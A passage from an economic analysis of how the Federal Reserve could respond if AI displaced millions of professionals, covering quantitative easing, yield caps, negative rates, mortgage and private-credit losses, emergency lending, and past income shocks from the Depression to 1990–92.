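Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman from 2006 to 2014, gives the best-known estimate of the two tools' combined effect in *The New Tools of Monetary Policy* (2020). He simulated many recessions in the Fed's main economic model and concluded that QE and forward guidance together were worth about three percentage points of extra rate cuts. Adding the 3.75 points of ordinary cuts gives 6.75, so by his estimate the Fed could almost match the 7.2 points the rule calls for in the worst case.

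His estimate applies when the neutral rate, including inflation, is between 2% and 3%. Below 2%, he found, the new tools could not make up for the lower bound, and he suggested considering a higher inflation target. Fed officials now estimate the rate at 3.1%, well above that threshold. In the BIS simulation, the real neutral rate in 2040 is between zero and about 2%, which is 2–4% once 2% inflation is added. If the rate fell toward the bottom of that range and inflation settled below target, the Fed would have less room for ordinary cuts, and the new tools would be less able to make up the difference.

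The estimate also depends on the public understanding and believing the FOMC's promises, and on QE working as well as early studies found. Brian Fabo, Martina Jančoková and colleagues compared 54 studies of QE in *Fifty Shades of QE* (2021). Central bank researchers reported larger effects on output and inflation than academics did, and tended to have better careers afterwards if they reported larger effects on output. This is a reason to treat three points as the optimistic end, though it doesn't prove that the central bank researchers' estimates are wrong.

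Since 2020, QE has also proved costly. After the Fed raised the policy rate above 5% to fight inflation, it paid banks more on their reserves than it earned on the bonds it had bought when yields were very low. It lost about $114 billion in 2023 and $78 billion in 2024. A central bank that issues its own money can keep operating after such losses, but the Fed stopped sending profits to the Treasury, which had received more than $100 billion in 2021. Andrew Levin, Brian Lu and William Nelson estimated in 2022 that the pandemic purchases would cost taxpayers about $760 billion over ten years.

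A new programme would carry the same risk. Suppose the Fed bought $4 trillion of bonds yielding 3% while paying 0.25% on reserves. It would earn $110 billion a year. If it had misjudged how much of the unemployment was structural, and rising inflation forced it to raise the policy rate to 5%, it would lose $80 billion a year. The mistake Cook warns about would be more expensive with QE than with rate cuts, because the Fed can reverse a rate cut at its next meeting but would hold the bonds for years.

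### Yield caps and negative rates

A central bank can announce a target yield, rather than a quantity of purchases, and buy as many bonds as needed to keep the market yield there. If investors believe the commitment, their own trading will largely hold the yield at the target, and the central bank may need to buy few bonds. A cap on five- or ten-year Treasury yields would also act on the rates that matter most for fixed-rate mortgages.

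Yield caps become a problem when inflation rises. The Fed capped long-term Treasury yields at 2.5% during the Second World War and still had the cap in place in 1947, when consumer prices rose 14%. It ended the cap only in 1951, after an open dispute with the Treasury, which wanted to keep borrowing cheap. The Reserve Bank of Australia capped three-year yields in 2020 and had to drop the cap abruptly in November 2021, because investors no longer believed it would keep rates low. The bank acknowledged in its own review that the disorderly exit had damaged its reputation. The Bank of Japan capped ten-year yields from 2016 to 2024 and came to own about half of the government's bonds. With US inflation at 3.5%, a cap could force the Fed to buy bonds without limit and push inflation higher.

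Central banks can also push the policy rate slightly below zero, since storing and insuring large amounts of cash costs money. The ECB went to −0.5%, and the Swiss and Danish central banks to rates of −0.75%. Going as low as the Swiss did would give the Fed less than one extra percentage point of rate cuts.

Banks hesitate to charge ordinary depositors, so their profits shrink as the policy rate falls below zero. Gauti Eggertsson, Ragnar Juelsrud and colleagues found that Swedish banks largely stopped passing cuts on to borrowers once deposit rates reached zero. Carlo Altavilla, Lorenzo Burlon and colleagues found a more favorable result in the euro area, where healthy banks charged companies for their deposits and companies with a lot of cash responded by investing more. In an AI shock, many such companies would be automating. Fed officials discussed negative rates in 2019 and didn't like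 them, partly because Americans keep trillions of dollars in money market funds, which would struggle to pay investors back in full if rates were negative.

### Who would gain from the purchases

QE raises spending largely by raising the prices of shares, bonds and houses. QE equivalent to a three-point rate cut might raise share prices by 12%, three times the earlier estimate for a one-point cut. That would add $7.2 trillion to the value of the stock market and about $216 billion a year to spending, three-quarters of what displaced households had cut.

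Very little of the gain would go to the people who had lost their jobs. The wealthiest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households own. If the 5 million displaced professionals each had $200,000 in shares, they would each gain $24,000, or $120 billion in all, which is less than 2% of the total. Those forced to sell early would do worse. After a 38% crash, the $200,000 would be worth $124,000. If someone then sold $50,000 of it to pay the mortgage and prices later returned to their old level, the shares sold would have been worth about $81,000.

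Buying mortgage bonds would be more useful to households than buying Treasuries. *How Quantitative Easing Works* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Palmer, 2020) found that the first round of mortgage-bond purchases led to much more refinancing of loans that government-backed companies could buy than of larger loans. But borrowers still needed a salary to qualify. Treasury purchases might partly finance the AI buildout, because investors who sold long-term Treasuries would look for other long-term bonds, and AI companies now issue many.

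Those bonds also compete with government debt for investors' money. According to the Federal Reserve's September minutes, data-centre companies' debt was yielding well above Treasuries because of its heavy volume and long terms. AI companies may need about $500 billion a year of outside funding, and the federal government already borrows close to $2 trillion a year. The illustrative shock would add roughly $150 billion a year to federal borrowing through lost income tax and unemployment benefits, after allowing for higher corporate tax.

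If this borrowing kept long-term rates high, cutting the policy rate to zero would lower mortgage rates less. QE could still help, because purchases would have a high term premium to reduce. The problem is also less likely when the policy rate is near zero, because spending would be very weak and AI investment would probably have fallen already. But government borrowing would continue, and it rises in a slump.

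### What the Fed is prepared to do

The Fed's rules still allow most of this. It can buy Treasuries and bonds guaranteed by government agencies, but not shares, and it could send money to households only if Congress arranged it. The FOMC's strategy statement, revised in August 2025, keeps the option of using all its tools when the policy rate is near zero. But the revision dropped the 2020 approach of letting inflation run moderately above 2% to make up for years below it, and that approach included a promise of low rates after a slump. The committee reaffirmed the revised statement without changes in January 2026, according to the Federal Reserve.

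Fed chairman Warsh is more reluctant to use unconventional policy than the rules imply. In August he called forward guidance essential in the 2008 crisis but wanted a limited role for it in normal times, partly because it may have slowed the response to inflation in 2021. He said unconventional policies might suit real crises but officials should otherwise use them "sparingly, if at all". Excerpts in EconomicGreenfield's *Kevin Warsh's June 17, 2026 Press Conference* (2026) show that the FOMC had already removed guidance from its June statement. Warsh also submitted no interest-rate projection that month, which *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026) reported as a sign of big changes to come.

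Two of the five task forces he set up in June cover these tools. The communications group will consider whether the Fed should give guidance at all. Money and Banking's *The Fed's five task forces* recommends publishing each official's projected interest rates next to that official's forecasts for unemployment and inflation. After mass layoffs, investors could then see how officials would respond to 7% unemployment, without the committee having to make a promise.

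The Federal Reserve's *Balance Sheet Policy* (2026) lists the leaders of the other group as the economists Karen Dynan, Raghuram Rajan and Jeremy Stein. Stein favors a large balance sheet, while Rajan has criticised QE for being hard to reverse, according to MetLife's *Smaller Fed, Bigger Questions* (2026). Warsh thinks large holdings distort markets and draw the Fed into decisions that belong to elected officials. Several of his colleagues dispute this view, according to Reuters' *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026). Christina Romer and David Romer of the University of California, Berkeley, saw "substantial downsides and no significant upsides" in trying to shrink the holdings greatly, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Fed Warned on Shrinking Balance Sheet in Lookback at Powell Era* (2026).

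By late October the balance sheet group had published no findings. Warsh expected its recommendations to reach the FOMC early in the first quarter of 2027 and thought they were unlikely to affect current policy. They could matter a great deal in a slump a year or two later. The market freezes of 2008 and 2020 were clearly crises. But mass layoffs of professionals could coincide with rising output and record profits, and officials who reserve QE for crises might wait to use it until falling share prices or mortgage defaults made the crisis clear.

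## Keeping mortgage and private credit markets working

Mortgage defaults would weaken the Fed's other tools. A bank that expects losses lends less to everyone, including people whose jobs are safe, so rate cuts would reach fewer borrowers. The damage would depend on how much the displaced professionals owe and who takes the loss if they stop paying.

### Who owes the money

American households owed $19.1 trillion at the end of September 2026, including $13.4 trillion in mortgage debt, according to Derby (2026), in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*. Home-equity lines, which let owners raise cash without giving up a 3% mortgage, grew by $23 billion in three months, the largest rise since 2005, according to International Business Times' *Americans Tap Home Equity At Fastest Pace In 21 Years* (2026). The student loan total below is for June and comes from the New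 York Fed's *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026). The income shares are rough and come from the Fed's distributional accounts and a 2020 Brookings analysis of student debt.

| Debt | Amount | Who owes it | Who usually takes the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $13.4 trillion | The top fifth of households by income owe a little under half | Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and federal insurance programmes on about two-thirds; banks and other investors on the rest |
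| Home-equity lines | $0.48 trillion | Mostly owners with above-average incomes | Banks and credit unions |
| Credit cards | $1.3 trillion | All income groups | Mostly banks |
| Car loans | $1.7 trillion | Mostly middle-income households | Banks, credit unions and car makers' finance companies |
| Student loans | $1.65 trillion | The top two-fifths by income owe nearly 60% | The federal government on about nine-tenths |

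Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, bundle them into bonds and guarantee the payments, so a bond's owner, whether a pension fund or the Fed, gets paid even if the homeowner doesn't pay. Two federal agencies, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), similarly protect lenders on loans with small down payments. Large banks keep comparatively few mortgages. Figures that the Federal Reserve (2026) published with its yearly test of large banks imply that the 32 biggest hold about $1.5 trillion, or 11% of the total.

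So far, the borrowers in trouble are mostly not the people AI threatens. About 5% of household debt was late in the third quarter, close to the pre-pandemic level. Card delinquencies rose sharply between 2022 and 2024, most of all in lower-income neighbourhoods (Lee, Mangrum and colleagues, 2026, *A Look at the Wider Divide in Credit Card Delinquency by Income*). The Mortgage Bankers Association found that 4.42% of mortgages were late, up 0.43 percentage points in a year (McBride, 2026, *MBA*). The share of FHA loans in foreclosure, 1.89%, is the highest since early 2017. The association's Marina Walsh notes that mortgage delinquency closely follows the unemployment rate, which is a reason to expect much more of it if unemployment reaches 7%.

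### Why borrowers with good credit stop paying

Most new mortgages now go to people with credit scores above 760, and almost none to people below 620, according to McBride's *Q3 NY Fed Report* (2026). Lenders were far less strict from 2003 to 2006. But credit scores measure past repayment, so an analyst with a score of 780 still has it the day after a layoff, despite losing the income that paid the mortgage.

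Economists have usually explained default by a double trigger, in which a borrower stops paying after losing income and also owing more than the house is worth. A borrower who has lost only income can sell the house and repay the loan. Suppose the household with the $600,000 mortgage bought its house for $750,000, and selling costs 7% of the price. After a 10% fall in prices, it could still sell, repay the loan and keep about $28,000. After a fall of more than 14%, a sale would no longer cover the debt. An owner who bought the same house years ago and owes $300,000 could repay the loan by selling after almost any fall.

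Ganong and Noel tested this explanation in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (2023), using mortgage records linked to bank accounts. They compared defaulters who were underwater, meaning they owed more than their homes were worth, with defaulters who still had equity. Borrowers with equity have no reason to default by choice, so their accounts show how far income falls when people default for lack of money. Income had fallen by nearly as much among the underwater defaulters. They concluded that negative equity alone caused only 6% of defaults among underwater borrowers. A loss of income or a similar shock caused 70% by itself, and the other 24% required both.

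Home equity protects lenders from losses better than it prevents missed payments. Many displaced professionals would fall behind on their mortgages even with substantial equity, because selling a house takes months and people put it off. If the lender then foreclosed, it would usually get its money back.

The same two economists compared forms of mortgage relief in *Liquidity versus Wealth in Household Debt Obligations* (2020). After the financial crisis, a government programme lowered some struggling borrowers' monthly payments and reduced the amount that others owed. Among people who owed far more than their homes were worth, forgiving about $70,000 of debt without changing the monthly payment had no detectable effect on default or spending. Cutting the payment by 10%, mostly by giving people longer to repay, reduced defaults by 22%.

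Extending the $600,000 loan to 40 years at the same 6.5% rate would lower the monthly payment by 7%, from $3,792 to $3,513. By Ganong and Noel's estimate, that might prevent about one default in six. If the lender also cut the rate to 4.5%, the payment would be about $2,700, but that is still 43% of a $75,000 salary, and somebody would have to absorb the lost interest.

### How large mortgage losses could be

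In Citrini Research's memo, investors begin to doubt the whole $13 trillion of mortgages. If 3 million of the 5 million people in the illustrative shock have mortgages averaging $350,000, they owe $1.05 trillion, or only 8% of that total.

Most of these borrowers would probably keep paying for a while. Kristopher Gerardi, Kyle Herkenhoff and colleagues found in 2013 that more than 80% of households with an unemployed head and less than two months of mortgage payments in savings were still up to date. If 20% of the 3 million defaulted and lenders lost a quarter of each loan, the losses would be about $52 billion. A professional whose pay has halved permanently is more likely to default than someone between jobs, so 40% is a reasonable high case. That would bring the losses to $105 billion, or 0.8% of all mortgage debt.

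A loss rate of a quarter is pessimistic for today's housing market. American homes were worth $59.6 trillion at the end of 2025, more than four times the mortgage debt, and very few owners had negative equity, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). But much of that wealth belongs to older owners, many of whom have no mortgage. Recent buyers in cities with many software and finance jobs have less equity and would try to sell at the same time as their neighbours.

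The Fed's annual stress test gives a second estimate. It calculates how large banks would fare in a hypothetical severe recession. In the 2026 version, unemployment rises by 5.5 points to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, share prices fall by 58% and GDP drops by 4.6%. The table shows the projected losses over nine quarters for the loans most relevant here.

| Loans held by the 32 banks | Projected losses | Share of loans lost |
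|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | $22.5 billion | 1.5% |
| Home-equity lines and second mortgages | $5.5 billion | 3.2% |
| Credit cards | $203.0 billion | 17.1% |
| Business loans | $158.2 billion | 9.0% |
| Commercial property | $76.5 billion | 8.8% |

The banks lose $708 billion across all their assets, but they earn $719 billion before loan losses over the same period. Their capital ratio, which is shareholders' money as a percentage of assets weighted by risk, falls from 12.8% to 11.2% and then recovers. The legal minimum is 4.5%. The lowest ratio for any bank is 6.7%, at First Citizens.

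A 1.5% loss on every American mortgage would total about $200 billion. That is large, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac alone needed about $190 billion from the Treasury after 2008.

This estimate is uncertain mainly because lenders have never seen unemployment like this among prime borrowers. Unemployment among college graduates peaked at about 5% after the financial crisis. There are roughly 65 million graduates in the labour force, so if nearly all of the 5 million displaced professionals had degrees, the rate would rise to around 10%. Loss models based on past recessions can only extrapolate to that level. Even so, a large error in the mortgage estimate would not make the big banks fail. Tripling their first-mortgage losses would cost them another $45 billion and lower their capital ratio at its worst point from 11.2% to about 10.8%.

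Banks could lose more on other loans than on mortgages. Card losses in the test are nine times mortgage losses, partly because people in trouble draw on their credit lines before they default, and professionals tend to have high limits. Office buildings would lose tenants if employers needed a sixth fewer professionals. The test assumes short-term rates fall by 3.6 points to 0.1%. With inflation at 3.5%, the Fed might cut much less, which would be harder on companies with floating-rate loans.

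### Loans to software companies

Companies can also borrow directly from investment funds and other non-bank lenders, which is known as private credit. In 2025, AI-related firms owed private lenders $200 billion, or 8% of all such loans, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. This implies a market of about $2.5 trillion. Software companies owe more, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the total by common estimates. Lenders liked them because their business customers paid for subscriptions year after year. In February 2026, software companies' share prices fell sharply as investors realised that AI could disrupt those businesses.

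Many software companies charge for each person who uses the product, so layoffs at their customers reduce their revenue. For example, a firm with $100 million of revenue, $30 million of earnings before interest and tax, and $180 million of debt at a floating rate of 10% would pay $18 million of interest a year. If its customers laid off a sixth of their users and its costs stayed the same, its earnings would drop to $13.3 million, and it could no longer pay the interest. If it defaulted, lenders would have few buildings or machines to seize.

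A rate cut helps this firm immediately, unlike a household with a fixed-rate mortgage. A two-point cut would lower the firm's interest to $14.4 million, still more than it could pay. If the Fed cut by the full 3.75 points, the interest would fall to about $11.3 million, which the firm could pay. It would still have to replace its lost customers before the loan came due.

Reported defaults on private credit were still fairly low in the spring of 2026, but that is weak evidence that borrowers are healthy. The Federal Reserve found heavy use of payment-in-kind terms, which let a borrower add unpaid interest to the debt. A firm that did this for a year with the loan above would owe $198 million, and its annual interest bill would rise to $19.8 million.

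Some business development companies, which are funds that lend to mid-sized businesses and sell shares to the public, received so many withdrawal requests in early 2026 that they limited how much investors could take out. Limits were still in place in the autumn, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese business press article about the Fed's November report on financial stability. The limits keep a fund from having to sell its loans in a hurry, but worried investors may sell other assets instead.

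Life insurers are a more important source of money for private credit. They have $11.2 trillion of assets, and by some estimates about a third of the investments backing their ordinary policies are various kinds of private loans, most with good credit ratings. Insurance suits this kind of lending because policyholders seldom withdraw early. However, the largest life insurers have high leverage by historical standards, meaning they hold a lot of assets for each dollar of their own capital. They also raise a small but growing share of their money from investors who can withdraw it more quickly.

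If $500 billion of private loans to software companies were outstanding, 30% defaulted and lenders recovered half of the defaulted amount, the loss would be $75 billion, similar to the estimate for mortgages. It would be harder to tell who had taken the loss, because the loans rarely trade and the funds that hold them estimate their value themselves. Lenders that can't tell which funds or insurers hold the bad loans may stop lending to all of them.

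### The AI companies' own debts

By October 2026, companies building AI infrastructure had issued more than $680 billion of debt that year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), an EconoTimes article on the Fed's November report. They accounted for about 31% of new bonds from highly rated non-financial companies, up from less than 6%. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, the utilities that serve them and the funds that finance them, according to the same article.

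Some of these companies are each other's customers and investors. Chip designers buy shares in AI firms that then buy their chips, and sometimes guarantee a minimum resale value for chips that serve as collateral. If AI firms needed less computing than they expected, the chip designers would sell fewer chips, their shares in those firms would fall in value, and they would have to pay out on any guarantees. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such circular financing makes it hard to gauge real demand.

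At the stress test's 9% loss rate for business loans, the banks would lose $90 billion on their $1 trillion, though the test's losses already include part of that. A bigger concern is that these debts could go bad at the same time as the others. If AI replaced professionals quickly and profitably, lenders would lose money on mortgages and software companies, but the AI firms would repay them. If AI fell short of expectations, lenders would lose money on the AI firms, but professionals would keep their jobs. In the BIS demand bottleneck, lenders would lose money on all of them, because lost salaries eventually reduce the revenue that AI companies borrowed against.

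### Debts that stay fixed while incomes fall

The American economist Irving Fisher described how debt can turn a slump into a depression in *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933). Worried borrowers sell assets to repay their loans, and prices fall because so many are selling at once. Repaying bank loans also shrinks the amount of money in circulation, which pushes prices down further. Each remaining dollar of debt is then harder to earn. Fisher estimated that Americans had reduced their debts by about 20% between 1929 and early 1933, but a dollar bought 75% more, so the real burden of their debts had risen by 40% (0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4).

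With inflation at 3.5%, this would not happen to the country as a whole. Household debt is about 60% of GDP. If total spending in dollars grew by 4.1%, as in the earlier calculation, and nobody borrowed more, the ratio would drop to 57% in a year. But the displaced borrowers would experience something close to what Fisher described. The 3 million with mortgages together earned $360 billion a year and owe $1.05 trillion, or 2.9 years of pay. At half their old salaries they would owe 5.8 years of pay, and raises for other workers would not reduce that burden.

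Gauti Eggertsson and Paul Krugman turned Fisher's argument into a model in *Debt, Deleveraging, and the Liquidity Trap* (2012). Half the households are patient and lend to the other half, who borrow as much as lenders allow. Then lenders suddenly lower the limit, and borrowers have to save to get below it. For total spending to hold up, the patient households must spend more, and only a lower interest rate persuades them to. The real rate that keeps everyone employed while borrowers repay is

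$$1 + r = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}Y + D_{\text{low}}}{\beta\left(\tfrac{1}{2}Y + D_{\text{high}}\right)}$$

$Y$ is national income, $D_{\text{high}}$ is the old limit on debt and $D_{\text{low}}$ is the new one. β, which is a little below 1, measures how much people value spending next year compared with spending now. With an income of 100 and a debt of 30, $r$ is 1.1% if the limit doesn't change and β is set to match today's neutral rate. If lenders cut the limit to 28 and borrowers have to repay the difference within a year, $r$ falls to −1.4%. With 3.5% expected inflation, the Fed could achieve that with a policy rate of 2.1%. With 1% expected inflation, it would need −0.4%, roughly as low as the ECB went.

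When the policy rate is stuck at zero, falling prices make things worse in this model, because borrowers then have to save even more.

The model probably overstates the effect in the United States. A bank can't demand early repayment of a fixed mortgage just because the owner lost a job, but it can cut card limits, freeze home-equity lines and refuse new loans. If those measures made borrowers repay or forgo half a percent of national income instead of 2%, the neutral rate would fall from 1.1% to about 0.5%.

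### Emergency lending and its legal limits

A central bank can lend when nobody else will. The usual principle, from the nineteenth-century English journalist Walter Bagehot, is to lend freely to sound firms, against good collateral and at a high interest rate. Suppose a fund owns loans that will eventually pay $100 million, but investors want their money now and buyers offer only $70 million. If the Fed lends the fund $60 million against those loans, the fund can pay the investors and wait for the loans to be repaid. The Fed then gets its money back with interest, and nobody takes a loss.

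Banks can borrow from the Fed like this at any time. Under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, the Fed can lend to other firms only in "unusual and exigent circumstances". In 2008 it used that power to support the sale of the investment bank Bear Stearns, lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, and finance investors who bought bundles of car, credit-card and student loans. In 2010 Congress limited the power to programmes that are open to a broad group of firms and approved by the Treasury secretary, and barred loans to insolvent companies. A life insurer with too many bad software loans could therefore not get a rescue like AIG's. Many insurers can, however, borrow from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a government-sponsored lending system.

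In 2020 the Fed went further because Congress gave the Treasury up to $454 billion to absorb losses. The Fed promised to buy as much as $750 billion of company bonds but bought only about $14 billion, because private buyers returned soon after the announcement. A programme for mid-sized businesses, which resemble private credit borrowers more closely, lent about $17 billion of a planned $600 billion. Banks had to keep part of each loan, and many firms didn't want more debt. Announcing support evidently helps a lot when investors are frightened but companies are basically sound, and much less when companies have lost their customers.

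Congress closed these programmes at the end of 2020 and barred the Treasury from using its standing emergency fund to back copies of most of them. It exempted the programme that finances investors in bundled loans, which the Fed could use to support the safest slices of private credit. Lending directly to struggling software companies would probably require a new law.

The Fed can buy guaranteed mortgage bonds, as it did in March 2020 when investors were selling them to raise cash, but this does little for the largest loans. In 2026, Fannie and Freddie could not buy new mortgages above $832,750 in most of the country, or above about $1.25 million in the most expensive areas. Well-paid couples in San Francisco or New York often borrow more than that, usually from a bank that keeps the loan.

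First Republic, a San Francisco bank that specialised in such customers, failed in May 2023 even though these borrowers almost never missed a payment. It had lent at low fixed rates, so its loans lost value when the Fed raised rates, and depositors withdrew their money. Because the value of a loan that is being repaid depends on interest rates, rate cuts after an AI shock would help a bank like this even while some of its borrowers were defaulting.

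### Payment pauses and bank buffers

In 2020, Congress let people with federally backed mortgages stop paying for up to a year, and agencies later extended that to 18 months for many of them. Roughly 8 million borrowers paused payments. Most recovered, because they went back to work and house prices rose quickly. Neither is likely for displaced professionals. A year's pause on the $600,000 mortgage would add about $45,500 to what the household owes, and its payment would still equal 61% of its new income when the pause ended. The pause would mainly give the household time to sell the house without a rush, which would also keep foreclosures from flooding the local market.

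Companies called servicers collect mortgage payments and normally have to advance the money to bondholders when borrowers don't pay. If 600,000 displaced households each paused $2,500 a month, servicers would have to find $1.5 billion a month. A short-term loan would solve this whole problem, but many servicers aren't banks and can't ordinarily borrow from the Fed. Walsh also lists recent changes to mortgage relief programmes among the current risks to borrowers.

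Bank regulators can help by letting banks use some of the capital they had to build up in better times. The Bank of England cut one such requirement from 1% of risk-weighted assets to zero in March 2020, and estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. The Fed has the same tool but has never set it above zero, so it has nothing to release. It also sets extra requirements based on stress tests, and in February 2026 it froze them until 2027. American regulators encouraged banks to use their capital buffers in 2020, although banks that go below the limits have to restrict dividends and bonuses. Fed economists later found that banks close to their limits lent less to small businesses than other banks did.

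### Losses that lending can't remove

Emergency lending is meant for lenders whose loans would be repaid if markets were calm. If the fund's $100 million of loans were worth only $50 million because its borrowers had lost their customers, the Fed would not get all of its $60 million back. Its lending would have moved part of the loss from the fund's investors to the public, which the law forbids the Fed to do knowingly.

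The same is true of a mortgage. Suppose the household can't make the payments on its $600,000 loan, and its house has dropped in value from $750,000 to $600,000. The household has lost its $150,000 of equity. If foreclosure costs and repairs take 15% of the sale price, the lender gets $510,000 and loses $90,000. If Fannie Mae guaranteed the loan, it takes the $90,000 loss. Fannie and Freddie together had about $170 billion of capital in late 2025, enough to cover the $105 billion high case. If losses exceeded their capital, they could draw on a Treasury commitment of about $250 billion. If a bank or insurer holds the loan, its shareholders take the loss first.

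Rate cuts can reduce such a loss by supporting house prices. If lower rates raised the sale price by 5%, the lender would recover another $25,500 but still lose $64,500.

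## Comparing the plan with past income shocks

Under the plan, a central bank would cut its policy rate enough to offset the lost spending, buy bonds if the rate reached zero, and lend to solvent firms if credit markets froze. No central bank has tried this in response to a collapse in professional pay. But large groups of Americans have lost income at least five times in the past century, and the Fed cut interest rates during each episode.

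For the 1930s the table uses the New York Fed's discount rate, the rate it charged on loans to banks, because the Fed did not yet set a target for the federal funds rate. The last column counts from the start of the national downturn.

| Episode | Who lost most income | Interest rate | Peak national unemployment | Time for unemployment to return to its starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm slump and Depression, 1929–33 | Farmers, then factory workers | 6% to 1.5%, then back up to 3.5% | About 25% | About 13 years |
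| 1990–92 | Factory and building workers, with more office staff than usual | 8.25% to 3% | 7.8% | Six years |
| China trade shock, 2000–2011 | Factory workers in particular towns | 6.5% to 1% in 2001–03 | 6.3% in 2003 | Almost back after five and a half years |
| 2007–09 | Factory and building workers, indebted homeowners | 5.25% to 0–0.25% | 10% | Nearly eight years |
| 2020–21 | Low-paid service workers | 1.5–1.75% to 0–0.25% | 14.8% | Two and a half years |

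### Farmers and the gold standard

About a fifth of American workers were in farming in the late 1920s, the same share of jobs that the exposed professional occupations have today. Farmers also owed a lot, because high crop prices during the First World War had encouraged them to borrow and buy land. Farm mortgage debt more than tripled between 1910 and 1923, by which time crop prices had already collapsed.

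*Sectoral Imbalances and Long Run Crises* (Delli Gatti, Gallegati, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2012) argues that farming caused much of the Depression. New machinery let farmers grow more, but people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. If output rises by 10% and the price has to fall by 20% to sell it, farmers' revenue falls by 12%. In the model, if people can move freely, the surplus farmers take factory jobs and everyone ends up better off. In the published version, *Mobility Constraints, Productivity Trends, and Extended Crises*, farm incomes fall below what a family needs to pay for the move, so the farmers stay, keep producing and push prices down further. They also buy fewer manufactured goods, and if factory wages don't fall, factories lay people off.

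Displaced professionals could get stuck in a similar way if they ran out of savings before they finished retraining. Demand for legal advice or software probably grows more than demand for wheat when the price falls, so those industries might not shrink. But the extra revenue would go to the owners and AI suppliers, and the former employees would be no better off.

Crop prices fell by more than half between 1929 and 1932, much too fast for mechanisation's gradual gains in productivity to be the whole explanation. World demand was also collapsing and money was tight. Whatever the cause, the losses spread beyond farming. Hausman, Rhode and Wieland, in *Farm Product Prices, Redistribution, and the Early U.S. Great Depression*, estimate that falling farm prices, incomes and spending may explain 10–30% of the drop in national output in 1930. Car sales fell most in crop-growing areas.

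Debt made the fall in farm income more damaging. Farm mortgages rose from about 1.6 years of farmers' net income in 1929 to about 4.5 years in 1932 because income fell, even though the debt itself shrank slightly. By 1933 lenders were foreclosing on nearly 4% of American farms a year. In the illustrative shock, the displaced borrowers' mortgages rise from 2.9 to 5.8 years of pay if their pay halves.

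The New York Fed cut its rate to 1.5% by May 1931, but prices were falling by about 10% a year, so the real rate was above 11%. In October it raised the rate to 3.5% in two steps because Britain had left the gold standard and investors were exchanging dollars for gold. Congress raised taxes in 1932. In April 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt ended the right to exchange dollars for gold at the old price, and the dollar fell.

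Industrial production then rose by 57% in four months, although it lost part of that gain by the autumn. World markets set the prices of cotton and wheat, so a cheaper dollar raised the dollar price of those crops at once. Hausman, Rhode and Wieland (2019), in *Recovery from the Great Depression*, found that car sales grew faster in states and counties where the local crops had gone up in price. The effect was larger in counties with heavier farm debts. The transfer of income to farmers accounted for a substantial part of that spring's growth, on plausible assumptions about how much more of their income farmers spent than other people did. Congress also paid farmers to plant less and made it cheaper for them to refinance their mortgages.

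In 1933 a change in monetary policy raised the incomes of farmers, the people who had lost most. It could do so because they still owned their land and had a crop to sell. But AI can do a laid-off analyst's work for 30% of the price, and a weaker dollar wouldn't change that. Hausman and colleagues warn against using 1933 as a guide to monetary changes in other circumstances.

### The "white-collar recession" of 1990–92

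A US recession began in July 1990 in banking and property in the north-east, and newspapers soon called it a white-collar recession. Eberts and Groshen, two economists at the Cleveland Fed, tested this description during the recession in *Is This Really a "White-Collar Recession"?* (1991). They found that about 1.58 million more people were unemployed in February 1991 than a year before. White-collar workers held 57.5% of jobs but made up only 30% of the increase, while blue-collar workers held 29% of jobs and made up 66%.

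That was an early count. By the end of 1991, white-collar unemployment had risen by about as many people as blue-collar unemployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue-Collar Worker Profile and White-Collar Contrasts*. In earlier recessions, the blue-collar increase had been two to four times as large as the white-collar one. But there were twice as many white-collar workers, so each was about half as likely as a blue-collar worker to have become unemployed.

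Farber (1993), in *The Incidence and Costs of Job Loss*, used surveys of people who had lost jobs to make a more precise comparison between 1982–83 and 1990–91. The share of men aged 40 to 60 with at least four years of college who reported losing a job for business reasons rose from 3.9% in the first period to 5% in the second, even though unemployment was much higher in the first. Yet over the whole decade, men who had not finished high school lost their jobs at more than twice the rate of male college graduates, 10.8% against 4.3%. Farber also found that people who had lost jobs were less likely than others to be working, and those who were working were more likely to be part-time. These effects faded with time after the job loss and did not change systematically over the decade. People who found new full-time jobs still had substantial earnings losses compared with full-time workers who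 had not lost their jobs.

About 5.5 million Americans permanently lost jobs in 1991 and 1992, according to Gardner (1995) of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The illustrative shock is nearly as large, but it happens in one year instead of two and is concentrated in a fifth of the workforce. People who lost jobs in 1991 and 1992 were more likely to have found new ones by the time they were surveyed than people who had lost jobs a decade earlier.

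Eberts and Groshen explained that companies had tended to keep their office staff in bad times because they needed these workers to win back customers and solve technical problems, and could cut their bonuses instead of their jobs. Neither reason would protect someone whose work an AI system could do. Eberts and Groshen also predicted that employers would look harder at white-collar costs as the number of blue-collar jobs shrank.

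The Fed cut its rate 18 times between July 1990 and September 1992, according to a history published by the Kansas City Fed. Household debt was about 60% of GDP, close to today's ratio. For a while the cuts seemed to do little. In October 1991, after the rate had fallen three percentage points, the economist John Makin (1991) wrote that banks didn't want to lend and most households didn't want to borrow. Fed chairman Alan Greenspan spoke of "headwinds". But mortgage rates fell from about 10% in 1990 to below 7% in the autumn of 1993, and millions of people refinanced. A senator quoted in the Congressional Record (1994) credited the rate cuts with easing the debts of households and firms. The same cuts would help fewer borrowers now, because two-thirds of fixed-rate mortgages already have rates below 5%.

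Fiscal policy did little. Congress had agreed to raise taxes in 1990 to reduce the deficit, and it waited until November 1991 to extend unemployment benefits.

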